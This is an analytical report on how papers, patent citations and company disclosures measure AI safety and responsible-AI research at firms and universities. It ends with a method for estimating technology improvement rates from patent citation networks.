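The venue can decide a borderline case. Suppose an abstract on interpretability scores 0.6. If the paper appeared at a general machine learning conference, its title and venue might score 0.1, for a total of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and it would count as conventional AI. If it appeared at FAccT, its title and venue might score 0.9, for a total of 0.69, and it would count as responsible AI. Because the classifiers were trained mainly on papers from conferences on ethics and fairness, they probably miss a lot of technical safety work at general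 AI conferences.

The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen papers by hand and found that the labels were 92.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy is a weak test for a rare category. In a collection of almost six million papers, they found 10,799 responsible-AI papers with authors only from universities or only from firms, or about one in 550. Unless responsible-AI papers were much more common among the 500, a program that labelled every paper as not responsible AI would have been over 99 per cent accurate.

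The researchers' groupings of these papers also raise doubts about precision. The typical words of the group they named "Equitable AI" are "poverty", "inequality", "income", "wealth" and "households", which suggests that it contains ordinary economics papers with little connection to AI. Universities produce far more economics papers than companies do, so such errors would inflate the universities' count and exaggerate the gap.

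To address doubts about the classifier, Ahmed and colleagues retrained it separately on journal articles, conference papers and earlier FAccT papers. They also searched for more than 170 keywords suggested by experts and, in another check, had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the papers. Every version showed the same gap between firms and universities, so the gap is unlikely to come from one choice of software. The checks are less reassuring about the definition of responsible-AI research, because all the methods looked for the same broad subject, and the researchers compared the language model's labels partly with those of their own classifier.

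Conference attendance is better evidence because it can be measured without a classifier. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29 to 37 per cent at ten conventional AI conferences but stayed between about 20 and 23 per cent at three responsible-AI conferences. More than 250 firms took part in each of the conventional conferences, compared with 33, 28 and six in the responsible-AI conferences, though these are much smaller. The firms that did take part were influential, as half of the 50 most cited papers from the three conferences have an industry author.

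### How often patents cite the papers

For the patent analysis, the researchers used Reliance on Science, a dataset of more than 32 million citations from American patents to scientific papers. They examined papers from firms and universities separately because companies tend to cite industry research, especially their own, more than academic research. For comparison, they also counted citations to conventional AI papers and to papers on other subjects.

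| Papers from 2010 to 2022 that US patents cite | From firms | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Conventional AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Other subjects | 26,970 | 140,508 |

Among AI papers from firms, patents cite about 86 conventional papers for every responsible-AI paper. But this ratio compares counts, and there are far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite, so a fair comparison needs the share of each group that patents cite.

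We can estimate this share roughly. To widen their search, Ahmed and colleagues added 3,311 firm papers and 30,326 university papers that contained the experts' keywords. They appear to have counted these papers as responsible AI, since they say the papers caused a slight over-count. If so, patents cite at most 88 of 3,311 responsible-AI papers from firms, or 2.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent of all the firm papers in the analysis. For universities, the share is at most 1.3 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent of all papers. Patents would then cite a responsible-AI paper at most about half as often as an average paper. This is a real difference, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the ratio of 86 to one. The average covers all subjects, so the gap with conventional AI may be wider.

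IBM, Microsoft and Google own the most patents that cite responsible-AI papers, and they also publish much of the research. Researchers who studied these patents see this as consistent with the theory of absorptive capacity, which holds that a company must do research itself to make good use of other people's. But these companies also hold many patents of every kind and may be citing their own papers. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need each company's citations to outside responsible-AI research as a share of all its citations.

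### Young papers and old patents

A paper needs time to attract patent citations, and research on responsible AI is younger than most AI research. To illustrate how much this could matter, we assume that in both fields no patent cites a paper in its first three years, and that 1 per cent of the original papers receive their first patent citation each year after that.

| Year of publication | Share cited by the end of 2022 | Conventional papers | Cited | Responsible-AI papers | Cited |
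|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7% | 300 | 21 | 100 | 7 |
| 2016 | 3% | 300 | 9 | 100 | 3 |
| 2020 | 0% | 400 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |

Inventors find the two fields equally useful, yet patents cite three times as many conventional papers. Such an age difference could explain the entire roughly twofold gap in the estimate above. An analyst could test this by comparing papers from the same year.

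Truncation is much worse in the second dataset that Ahmed and colleagues used, which contains 141,770 AI patents and ends in 2018. These patents cite three responsible-AI papers from firms and 17 from universities, compared with 1,438 and 1,949 on conventional AI. FAccT held its first conference in 2018, so even a patent filed that December could have cited only one year of its papers. The counts of three and 17 are therefore almost useless to a regulator who wants to know how companies use the research today.

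The researchers acknowledge that the delay may lead them to underestimate the influence of responsible AI, and that they counted only granted patents. They answer that some AI patents cite recent papers on conventional AI, so companies can pick up new research quickly. These citations would count against the age explanation only if the conventional papers were, on the whole, as recent as the responsible-AI papers.

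### Who adds a citation, and why

A patent can cite a paper that had no influence on the invention. An examiner may add a FAccT paper that the company behind the detector for altered images has never heard of. The company's lawyer may also list papers as a precaution, because American applicants must disclose earlier work that they know to be relevant. In both cases, an analyst would count the paper as research that entered an invention.

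It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overlook research that a product depends on. An engineer at the company might learn a method from an open-source program without reading the paper behind it, and the patent would then not cite the paper.

Neither team's counts separate these cases. Septiandri and colleagues considered classifying the purpose of each citation by looking for words such as "use" and "extension", but gave up because they had no reliable examples to check the results against. They note that earlier researchers reached an F1 score of only 0.67 on this task. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the link between research and products with an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots, which cites an AIES paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems. The subjects are closely related, but the citation alone doesn't show whether IBM's inventors used the paper.

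Reading the patents would settle many of these questions, and there are few enough to read. Only 246 patents cite the 88 firm papers, and 983 cite the 396 university papers. American patents mark the references that examiners added, so a reader could set those aside and check whether the description or claims contain the method from the paper. Doing the same for a sample of patents that cite conventional AI papers would show whether citations to responsible-AI papers are less meaningful or only less frequent.

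### Use that leaves no patent

Companies can use research without patenting anything, and a count of patent citations would probably miss that use. Ahmed and colleagues list several examples. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness and methods to reduce bias. Salesforce set up an office for ethical use in 2018, and the German software company SAP obtained certification for how it manages AI.

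Some research on responsible AI is also unsuitable for patents, as the researchers concede. An argument about when a hospital should refuse to use a classifier, for example, cannot be an invention the way a new method of training one can. This weakens the comparison with conventional AI research, which consists largely of technical methods. A fairer test would compare only technical papers from both groups, such as those on explaining a model's output and those on improving its accuracy.

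Counting only patents may miss much of the research that companies use. Of the 894 papers that Septiandri and colleagues traced to a patent or a code repository, 797 had only a repository. If companies used the code from just a tenth of these, the number of papers in use would be nearly double the number in patents.

### Research that shapes rules

Research can also affect products through the law. Septiandri and colleagues note that the draft EU AI Act refers to datasheets and model cards, which researchers proposed for describing datasets and AI models. A company that writes a model card to comply with a rule is using responsible-AI research but has no reason to file a patent. Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such effects and suggest comparing the topics of papers with those of draft laws.

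*MAIR* (2021) is a framework that links research articles on explainable AI to national strategies and regulations. It is based on the idea that researchers identify risks, regulators respond with rules, and the rules then push people to develop new methods. A regulator could use such links alongside patent citations, although a shared topic is weaker evidence of influence than an explicit reference.

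Regulation could also explain why companies publish this research. A 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, *Scientific publications as proactive regulatory strategy*, examines responsible AI and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite the paper, say its patent analysis suggests that firms' publications on responsible AI may serve regulatory or reputational purposes more than product development.

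Low citation counts are consistent with this motive, but they are equally consistent with papers that are recent, cover subjects that can't be patented, or are used in work that companies don't patent. The regulatory explanation would be much more convincing if, after a new privacy law passed, the companies it affected kept the same products but began to publish more on responsible AI than similar companies it didn't affect.

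A regulatory motive doesn't rule out practical use either. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that staff often point to existing or expected regulation to persuade their company to invest in responsible AI. Explainability research probably has both a regulatory motive and a practical use, since Ahmed and colleagues suggest that explainable products can help a company satisfy regulators and win customers. A company might publish an explainability method to impress a regulator and also build it into its product to comply with the law.

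### What applies to technical safety

Most of the 1,747 papers in the first study are not about AI safety technology. Fairness, privacy, accountability and sustainability account for 87 per cent of the total. Some of the privacy papers describe defences against attacks on models, which could count as safety technology, but explainability is the only one of the five topics that clearly does. The study's most direct result for technical safety is therefore that American patents had cited 12 of the 219 explainability papers by 2022.

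None of the five topics covers robustness, monitoring or the control of harmful outputs. Dropping "robustness" probably helped precision, but it removed the keyword closest to research on adversarial examples, the largest of the eight safety clusters that Toner and Acharya found. Companies may patent defences against attacks more readily than fairness methods, so the low share for responsible AI as a whole could be a poor guide to the share for robustness.

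Ahmed and colleagues used a still broader definition, which includes ethical and moral questions and the social effects of AI. Their ten main groups of papers include one on explainable AI and none on robustness. They found that firms focus more on explainability, privacy and algorithmic fairness, while universities write more about ethics, human rights and social effects. Words such as "safety", "security", "harm" and "oversight" were about equally common in research from firms and universities. Their finding that companies neglect responsible AI is therefore better supported for ethics and social effects than for technical safety.

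Their sample also leaves out technical safety research that companies publish without peer review, such as preprints and company reports. The researchers cite an Anthropic preprint on training a model with written principles and an Anthropic report on interpreting a model's internal workings as examples of substantial industry research.

Existing data could provide a direct estimate for technical safety. An analyst could match the 15,197 papers in Toner and Acharya's eight clusters with Reliance on Science and compare each paper with conventional AI papers from the same year and kind of venue. The results would also show which of their three areas of safety research appears most often in patents.

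## What AI companies patent, publish and keep internal

OpenAI offers developers a free tool that flags sexual, hateful or violent text and text that promotes self-harm. It counts as AI safety technology because it helps control harmful outputs. OpenAI announced the tool, a technical paper and a test dataset in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. The paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), describes how Markov, Zhang and colleagues defined the categories, checked the labels and searched for rare examples to train on.

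OpenAI also applied for a patent on what seems to be the same classifier. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a commercial firm, lists an application with a 2024 publication number for a model that detects the same four kinds of content. An analyst who added papers and patents together would therefore count this work twice, once as a 2022 paper and once as a 2024 patent application. Much of the safety work at AI companies probably leaves less of a public record, because each company decides what to disclose.

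### Rankings by papers and by patents

CSET's company tracker, PARAT, shows how much a ranking depends on the type of document. The table combines data on 691 companies from the December 2024 edition of ETO's *Private-Sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* with two of the tracker's company pages, *OpenAI* and *Anthropic*. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

| Company | AI papers | Rank | AI patents | Rank | Patents per paper |
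|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 11,213 | 1 | 4,387 | 6 | 0.4 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 3 | 9,135 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 4 | 10,493 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Samsung | 3,534 | 8 | 7,228 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 10 | 1,072 | 27 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 166 | 70 | 28 | 202 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 262 | 0 | 398 | 0 |

Tencent has more than twice as many AI patents as Alphabet but fewer than half as many papers. ETO advises against using the tracker to rank companies in AI overall, and warns that delays in the data most affect companies that are new or have recently begun to publish or patent more. OpenAI and Anthropic are among these companies.

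Company rankings also depend on the database. CSET found that IBM had the most AI patents from 2010 to 2019 among the companies it tracked, followed by Microsoft, Google, Ping An and Baidu. In a database of all patent owners, the order was IBM, Baidu, Tencent, Samsung and the State Grid Corporation of China. One possible reason Baidu ranked ahead of Microsoft and Google in the second list is that CSET had merged subsidiaries and alternative spellings by hand for the tracked companies. Adding more companies can't explain the change, since it wouldn't affect the order of these three.

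PARAT puts 20 of OpenAI's 166 papers and four of Anthropic's nine in its safety category. OpenAI's safety papers grew by 75 per cent between 2020 and 2023, while its AI research overall shrank by 11 per cent. With so few papers, that growth could mean a rise from four a year to seven. PARAT's OpenAI page shows no safety category for patents. It also lists no language processing patents, even though OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which suggests that the patent categories miss a good deal.

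### How many patents the AI laboratories have

Other sources give quite different totals. Using data from the company IFI Claims, Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported 671 American patent applications from Google in 2025, 585 from Microsoft, 27 from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, and none from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek or Elon Musk's xAI. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) adds worldwide totals from the same data.

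| Source | What it counts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI patents, to 2025 and 2024 respectively | 28 | 0 |
| Axios | American applications in 2025 | 27 | 7 |
| IPWatchdog | Worldwide applications in 2025 | 35 | 8 |
| PatentVest | Patent families owned, July 2026 | 69 | about 17 |
| PatentVest | Families the company filed itself | 49 | about 1 |

Axios's 2025 figures probably count patent applications that became public that year, many of which were first filed in 2023 or 2024. Axios describes the applications as filed in 2025, but most applications first filed after January 2025 were still secret when it published the figures in July 2026.

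AI companies also own patents on inventions they didn't make. OpenAI acquired 16 patents with the chip company Rain and four with the database company Rockset, and PatentVest found no filings by OpenAI itself from before mid-2022. Anthropic bought nearly all its patents, the oldest of which originated at IBM years before Anthropic existed. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* gives a total of 61 patents in September 2025, presumably because it counts documents rather than families. That total greatly overstates the number of Anthropic's own inventions.

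The 49 families that OpenAI filed include repeats. PatentVest lists the American and international applications for ChatGPT's memory feature separately, although it describes them as the same invention and they would normally belong to one family. It estimates that the portfolio covers 34 to 36 distinct inventions and that repeat filings inflate the count by about a third. These figures roughly fit the 49 families but not all 69, so the estimate probably excludes the patents OpenAI bought.

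### Safety in OpenAI's patents

PatentVest concludes that OpenAI has no patents on alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developers intend. AI safety technology is a broader category, and several of the filings that PatentVest describes include some form of it:

| Subject of the filing | Safety element | Role in the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Detects four kinds of harmful text | Main purpose |
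| Agent that operates a computer (two filings) | Blocks an action if the AI's description of it looks dangerous | One feature |
| Builder for custom assistants | Checks each new assistant against company policy | One feature |
| Removal of personal information | Strips private details from text | Main purpose, but concerns privacy |

The safety share of OpenAI's own filings is 2 per cent if only the classifier counts as safety and 10 per cent if all five do. A keyword search of abstracts would probably find the classifier but could easily miss the agent's safety check. PatentVest worked mainly from the patents' descriptions, so the claims may not protect every feature it mentions.

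PatentVest reports that OpenAI published its work on human-feedback training without patenting it. A patent search would therefore miss what may be the company's most widely used contribution to safety.

One person could read all of OpenAI's patents within a few weeks. Finding the safety-related ones among Google's 671 American applications from a single year would require a classifier, with experts reading a sample to check it. Without that work, it is unclear how many of the 671 concern safety, and Google's much larger total shows only that it files more patents.

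### Why a company patents, publishes or keeps a method secret

PatentVest argues that OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps the rest secret. A patent is hard to enforce if its owner can't tell who is copying the invention. Anyone can see that a rival's chatbot edits text inside a document, but outsiders can't see which training method the rival runs on its own computers. Patenting a training method would show competitors how it works and give the owner little chance of catching those who copy it.

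If this reasoning is right, patents will under-represent safety methods used in training, such as the choice of examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The reasoning is PatentVest's interpretation, not a policy OpenAI has announced. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims offers it some support, telling Axios that some AI companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents.

Companies may also keep some safety research, such as the design of their best filters, unpublished for security reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 IAPS review by Delaney, Guest and Williams, points out that publishing the details of a safeguard could help people get around it.

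Publishing can help AI companies recruit researchers. The head of one company, quoted in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024), said that researchers would not come for money alone, without recognition from their peers. Publishing a method also prevents rivals from patenting it later, but in the United States its inventors can still apply for a patent within a year of publication, so the same method can appear first as a paper and then as a patent.

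| Choice | Main attraction | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Exclusive rights, or protection against lawsuits | Usually appears after 18 months |
| Paper or preprint | Credit, recruitment, blocking rivals' patents | Appears quickly if the database covers the outlet |
| Code or a free service | Other people use and test the method | Appears only if a paper or patent accompanies it |
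| Secrecy | Rivals and attackers learn nothing | Does not appear |

A change in a company's policy on publishing or patenting can therefore look like a change in its research. Suppose a company develops 20 safety methods in one year, publishes ten and patents two. The next year it develops 30, publishes eight and patents four. It has developed 50 per cent more methods, but published 20 per cent fewer and patented twice as many.

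What analysts can infer from a patent also depends on why the company filed it. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against it, help someone else do so, or harm OpenAI or its users. Crouch (2024), on the patent law blog Patently-O, finds the pledge ambiguous and suspects it may be mostly public relations. If OpenAI means it, a patent on a safety method need not stop others from using the method. The patent is also weaker evidence of expected sales than analysts usually assume, because OpenAI may want it mainly to deter lawsuits.

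OpenAI may have had other motives for its early filings. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that the company had obtained some patents within nine or ten months, and inferred that it wanted them for enforcement or licensing negotiations. Patents granted this quickly become public well before the usual 18 months after filing, so OpenAI's filings can appear earlier than those of a company that waits. At the time, all of OpenAI's published applications were American, so a count of international patent families would have included none of them.

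### What the companies publish about safety

Delaney and his colleagues looked for papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They counted 61 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into eight approaches. Another version of the review gives 80, almost a third more, so anyone who uses the count as a baseline should specify the version.

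IAPS identified three approaches with few or no papers that companies also have little incentive to take up:

- multi-agent safety, which concerns several AI systems acting together
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it
- safety by design

The researchers considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, ease its regulatory burden or make its products more useful. Considering these incentives alongside a paper count is sensible, because a gap in published research is more worrying when the company also has no private reason to fill it.

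*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It classifies 1,178 of them, or 12.5 per cent, as safety and reliability research. This category includes bias, policy and social effects, so it is closer to responsible AI than to AI safety technology.

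To find these papers, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "control" and "testing", which removed about half of the collection. A language model then rejected most of the rest and gave each remaining paper one of eight topics. The article names three different models as the classifier at various points and does not report how often the labels matched human readers' labels.

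Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half a paper. By this count, the companies wrote 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Safety accounted for 16 per cent of the company papers and 12 per cent of the university papers. Google DeepMind wrote 969 (63 per cent) of the company papers, so the company averages mostly reflect Google DeepMind.

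The comparison isn't quite even. The main source, OpenAlex, had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers added research and blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from Meta's. They counted all of these additions as generative AI research, while papers from everyone else had to contain particular keywords. The additions made a large difference for Anthropic, which has 62 papers in this study even after the adjustment for authorship but only nine in PARAT.

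Citation counts are even less reliable. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's best-known paper on human-feedback training, which has about 13,000 citations, and include only an earlier version with none. Adding these citations would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. The count therefore captures almost none of the influence of this technique, which is also missing from OpenAI's patents.

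### Neglected or unpublished?

Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers focus on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the subject of OpenAI's classifier. They concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of AI systems in use.

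The 4 per cent depends on short lists of keywords. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a study of errors in diagnosing patients could easily be missed. Each paper could also have only one topic label, and several studies of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) went under alignment instead of risks after release. Better keyword lists would probably raise the share, though they might not change the general pattern.

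A more serious difficulty is that published papers can't show whether a company has neglected a problem or studied it privately. Strauss and colleagues themselves point out that a company might keep quiet to avoid lawsuits, since records of how people use a chatbot can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. The more plausible this explanation is, the less a regulator can infer from a shortage of papers about how much work the company has done.

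Strauss and colleagues also suggest that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. Their evidence is a press report that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons, and a fall in publications between 2023 and 2024 that was especially steep at DeepMind. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less. Universities have much weaker commercial reasons for secrecy, so part of the fall may have another cause, such as recent papers missing from the database.

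The decline also covers all generative AI research, not just safety research. Work on alignment and testing accelerated over the whole period, according to the same study. These data provide little evidence that DeepMind now hides more of its safety work, though it may well have become more secretive. A stronger test would compare a company's safety papers with its other papers, and use the universities to estimate how many recent documents are missing from the database.

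### Safety information outside both databases

Companies also describe their safety work in system cards, which they publish with new models to report tests, risks and safeguards. Strauss and colleagues excluded these cards, and patent databases don't contain them. If a company tests whether its model can persuade people to act against their interests and reports the result only in a system card, neither count includes the test.

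Incident reports are another source. Strauss and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report that describes people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. A regulator who wants to know whether monitoring works in practice may find such a report more useful than many papers on how to monitor a model.

Counting documents such as system cards and incident reports would not help much. A company with more models will publish more system cards, and a rise in incident reports could mean more misuse, better detection or greater openness. A regulator would have to read the documents and compare what each company tested, what it found and what it changed. The companies also choose what to include, so Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to the underlying records. Academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more,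 and regulators could compel disclosure.

### Do companies that commit to responsible AI patent more?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether companies' commitments to responsible AI correlate with patents. Ahmed and Jia searched the websites of 8,734 firms that work with AI and found that only 125 had published responsible-AI principles in English. They then tested which characteristics predicted whether a firm published them, controlling for size, revenue, research spending and industry.

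The number of AI papers was the best predictor in the basic model. An increase of one unit raised the odds by about 30 per cent. The unit is logarithmic, so if the model used natural logarithms, one unit means roughly 2.7 times as many papers. AI patents had no clear relationship with the principles (p = 0.70, compared with 0.001 for papers). The data could not distinguish any effect of patents from chance, but this does not prove that patents make no difference.

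Ahmed and Jia explain this result by arguing that firms adopt principles to attract AI scientists, who are hard to recruit and often care about responsible AI. Demand for scientists with doctorates in deep learning, who were in shortest supply, predicted adoption, while demand for other AI scientists did not. This pattern fits their explanation, but the firms that recruit deep learning scientists are also the most visible AI companies and may face more public pressure to publish principles.

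In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (2025), Xiong, Xu and colleagues measured firms' attention to responsible AI from earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, rather than from published principles. They used a dictionary of 480 terms and language models to find mentions of the subject in 2,452 calls held between 2011 and 2021 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Firms whose executives paid more attention to responsible AI later obtained more patents, and those patents had more impact.

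| | Ahmed and Jia | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Firms with AI patents or AI job advertisements | S&P 500 companies |
| Sign of commitment | Published principles | Mentions in earnings calls |
| Patents counted | AI patents | Patents on any subject |
| Question | Do earlier patents predict principles? | Does attention predict later patents? |

The findings don't conflict, because the studies measure different things in opposite directions. For example, a retailer's executives might talk about fair algorithms while the company patents new packaging. That would support the relationship Xiong and colleagues found, even if the retailer had no AI patents and had published no principles. They also found a stronger effect in low-technology industries, so their result may have little bearing on companies like OpenAI.

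Xiong and colleagues suggest that attention to responsible AI leads firms to hire more people with AI skills and makes innovation less risky. A simpler possible explanation is that well-managed firms with money to invest do more of many things, including talking about responsible AI and filing patents. Neither study counted safety patents, so a regulator can't use either to judge whether a company that promises responsible AI also develops the technology to deliver it.

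## Estimating from patents how fast a technology improves

A company that patents 20 defences for its chatbot may have made the chatbot much safer or hardly safer at all. Counts of patents and papers measure activity, but a regulator may care more about whether safety methods improve as fast as the AI systems they are meant to protect. Researchers at MIT and the University of the Andes have used patents to estimate rates of improvement for almost every technology. Doing the same for AI safety would be difficult, mainly because safety is hard to measure.

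### Why relative speed matters

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. It may help to delay a technology that increases risk and speed up others that reduce it, as governments have done by favouring low-emission technologies to slow climate change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea.

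*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a forum post introducing the paper, distinguishes four kinds of technology. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify risk-increasing ones to make them less harmful, while defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying them. Substitute technologies offer similar benefits with less risk. A chatbot's built-in filter against dangerous requests would be a safety technology, and an email program that catches scams written by chatbots would be a defensive one. A count of AI safety patents would normally include the filter but not the email program, so it would miss some of the technologies a government might want to speed up.

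The proposal works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. Sandbrink and his colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and offer the approach as one source of policy options, not as a replacement for broader oversight. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps both conditions. A government that wants defences to stay ahead also needs to know how fast they and the technologies they protect against are improving.

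### From patents to a yearly rate

Over long periods, the performance of many technologies grows exponentially. Moore's law for computer chips is the best-known case, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises a study that found the same pattern in 73 performance measures from 28 areas of technology. In symbols:

performance after t years = starting performance × e^(k × t)

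The rate k differs greatly between technologies. Measuring it directly takes decades of performance data. Researchers had such data for only about 30 technologies, which covered less than 15 per cent of American patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) set out to estimate k for the rest in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*.

They began by dividing patents into domains, which are sets of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. To find domains, they grouped patents that share both a class in the old United States classification and a class in the IPC. For example, the American class for internal combustion engines has 62,113 patents and the nearest IPC class has 35,318. The 20,575 patents in both form a domain.

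Some overlaps occur by chance. The American class for image projectors has 9,282 patents, and the IPC class for electrical switchboards has 5,147. In a collection of 5,083,263 patents, chance alone would put about 9,282 × 5,147 ÷ 5,083,263, or 9.4, in both. Only two patents are in both, so the researchers discarded the pair. They assigned each patent to the largest overlap containing it and dropped overlaps with fewer than 100 patents. This left 1,757 domains, which contain 97 per cent of the patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015.

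The next step was to measure how central each patent is in the citation network, meaning how often it lies on a path of citations between other patents. If a patent cites three earlier patents and four later ones cite it, it connects 12 pairs of earlier and later patents, but if no later patent cites it, it connects none.

Old patents have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. To correct for this, the researchers compared each patent's centrality in the real network with its centrality in 1,000 shuffled versions. The shuffling changed which patents were connected but kept the number of citations each one made and received, the ages of those citations, and the share of them within the same field. They then ranked patents granted in the same year from 0 to 1 by how far the real centrality exceeded the shuffled values, so a typical patent scores 0.5.

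Finally, they fitted an equation to the 30 technologies with known rates, using the average centrality of each technology's patents three years after grant:

k = e^(6.217 × average centrality − 4.974) × e^(σ²/2)

The last factor corrects for fitting the equation to logarithms. Without this correction, the estimated rate is 15 per cent a year for an average centrality of 0.5 and 29 per cent for 0.6, so a small difference in centrality can nearly double the estimate.

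| Domain | Patents | Estimated rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network management, especially client-server software | 64,666 | 228.8% |
| Security of company networks | 1,870 | 202.5% |
| Image analysis and digital watermarking | 41,081 | 42.1% |
| Internal combustion engines | 20,437 | 14.0% |
| Candles | 124 | 2.8% |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 118 | 1.9% |

The average rate is 19 per cent, and about 83 per cent of domains improve by less than 25 per cent a year. The 20 fastest all involve software. Singh and colleagues describe the rates as yearly percentage changes, but the equation gives the exponent k. The difference is trivial for candles, but large for network management, where performance slightly more than triples each year if the rate is a percentage change and grows almost tenfold if it is an exponent.

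### How far to trust the rates

A 2018 study led by Triulzi used a closely related measure, the centrality of the patents that a domain's patents cite. Its correlation with the logarithm of the measured rate of improvement was 0.8, so it accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in that logarithm, a large share for a single number taken from citations.

The remaining error is large for a regulator who wants to compare two technologies. If the logarithms of the true rates have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of an estimate is 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.8. A domain with an estimated rate of 30 per cent a year could easily be improving by 16 or 55 per cent, and for about a third of domains the error would be larger than this. The method can distinguish a fast-improving technology such as software from a slow one such as candles, but it may not be able to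 show whether AI safety or AI in general is improving faster.

The estimates are also highest where researchers have the least data to check them against. Singh and colleagues note that people have rarely measured software performance over long periods, and that their estimates exceed the observed rates for many algorithms. For example, if the performance of network security had tripled every year, it would have grown about 59,000-fold in a decade, but it isn't obvious what measure of security improved that much. Encryption and login methods may be central because so many internet patents build on them, whether or not networks became harder to break into.

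Changes in patenting can affect the estimates too. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) applies two earlier patent-based formulas to corn breeding, once with patents filed up to 2005 and again with patents up to 2013, because patenting practices changed in between. AI patents would need a similar check after the recent American ruling that made some of them easier to obtain.

The number of patents in a domain explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the estimated rates of improvement. Combustion engines have more than ten times as many patents as company network security, but a far lower estimated rate. This isn't fully independent evidence that patent counts are a poor guide to improvement, because the rates are themselves estimates and the centrality measure already corrects for the size of each patent's main class. But it fits earlier research that Singh and colleagues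 cite, in which performance kept growing exponentially even when the number of patents did not.

### What the method would need for AI safety

AI safety has no patent class of its own. The detector for altered images would probably fall into the domain on image analysis, along with the classifiers it protects. Because the method could not separate the two, it would give both the same estimated rate, 42.1 per cent, and a regulator would conclude that protection was keeping pace. Network security has its own domains partly because the old American patent classification had a class for information security.

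The method can't be copied for recent patents either, because the old American classification ended in 2015. Its replacement, the CPC, builds on the IPC, so the overlap between the two would add little information. Singh and colleagues excluded one American class for this reason. However, the equation works with any accurate set of patents, so experts could select the safety patents themselves, though every such search has errors.

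The experts would also need enough patents that are old enough to score. Singh and colleagues required at least 100 patents per domain and acknowledge that the thousands of smaller groups they left out may include important emerging technologies. A patent filed in early 2024 and granted 28 months later would not have a three-year centrality score until 2029. The 2018 version avoids this wait because the cited patents are older, so it is the better choice for a young field.

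The hardest requirement to meet is a performance measure to test the estimates against. Chips have transistor counts and batteries have stored energy per kilogram. For a filter that blocks harmful requests, an analyst could track the share that gets through. A filter that improves from blocking 90 per cent to 99 per cent lets through a tenth as many, so by this measure its performance has risen tenfold. The share blocked is a more obvious measure, but it can't keep growing exponentially because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

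Even this assumes that the attacks stay the same. If attackers find new methods, an unchanged filter becomes less effective, but the equation can't give a negative rate. The lowest rate it can give, at a centrality of zero, is an improvement of 0.7 per cent a year.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

AI researchers already compare models using many standard safety tests, called benchmarks. Scores on these tests could in principle supply the missing performance histories. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores reflect safety or only a model's general ability.

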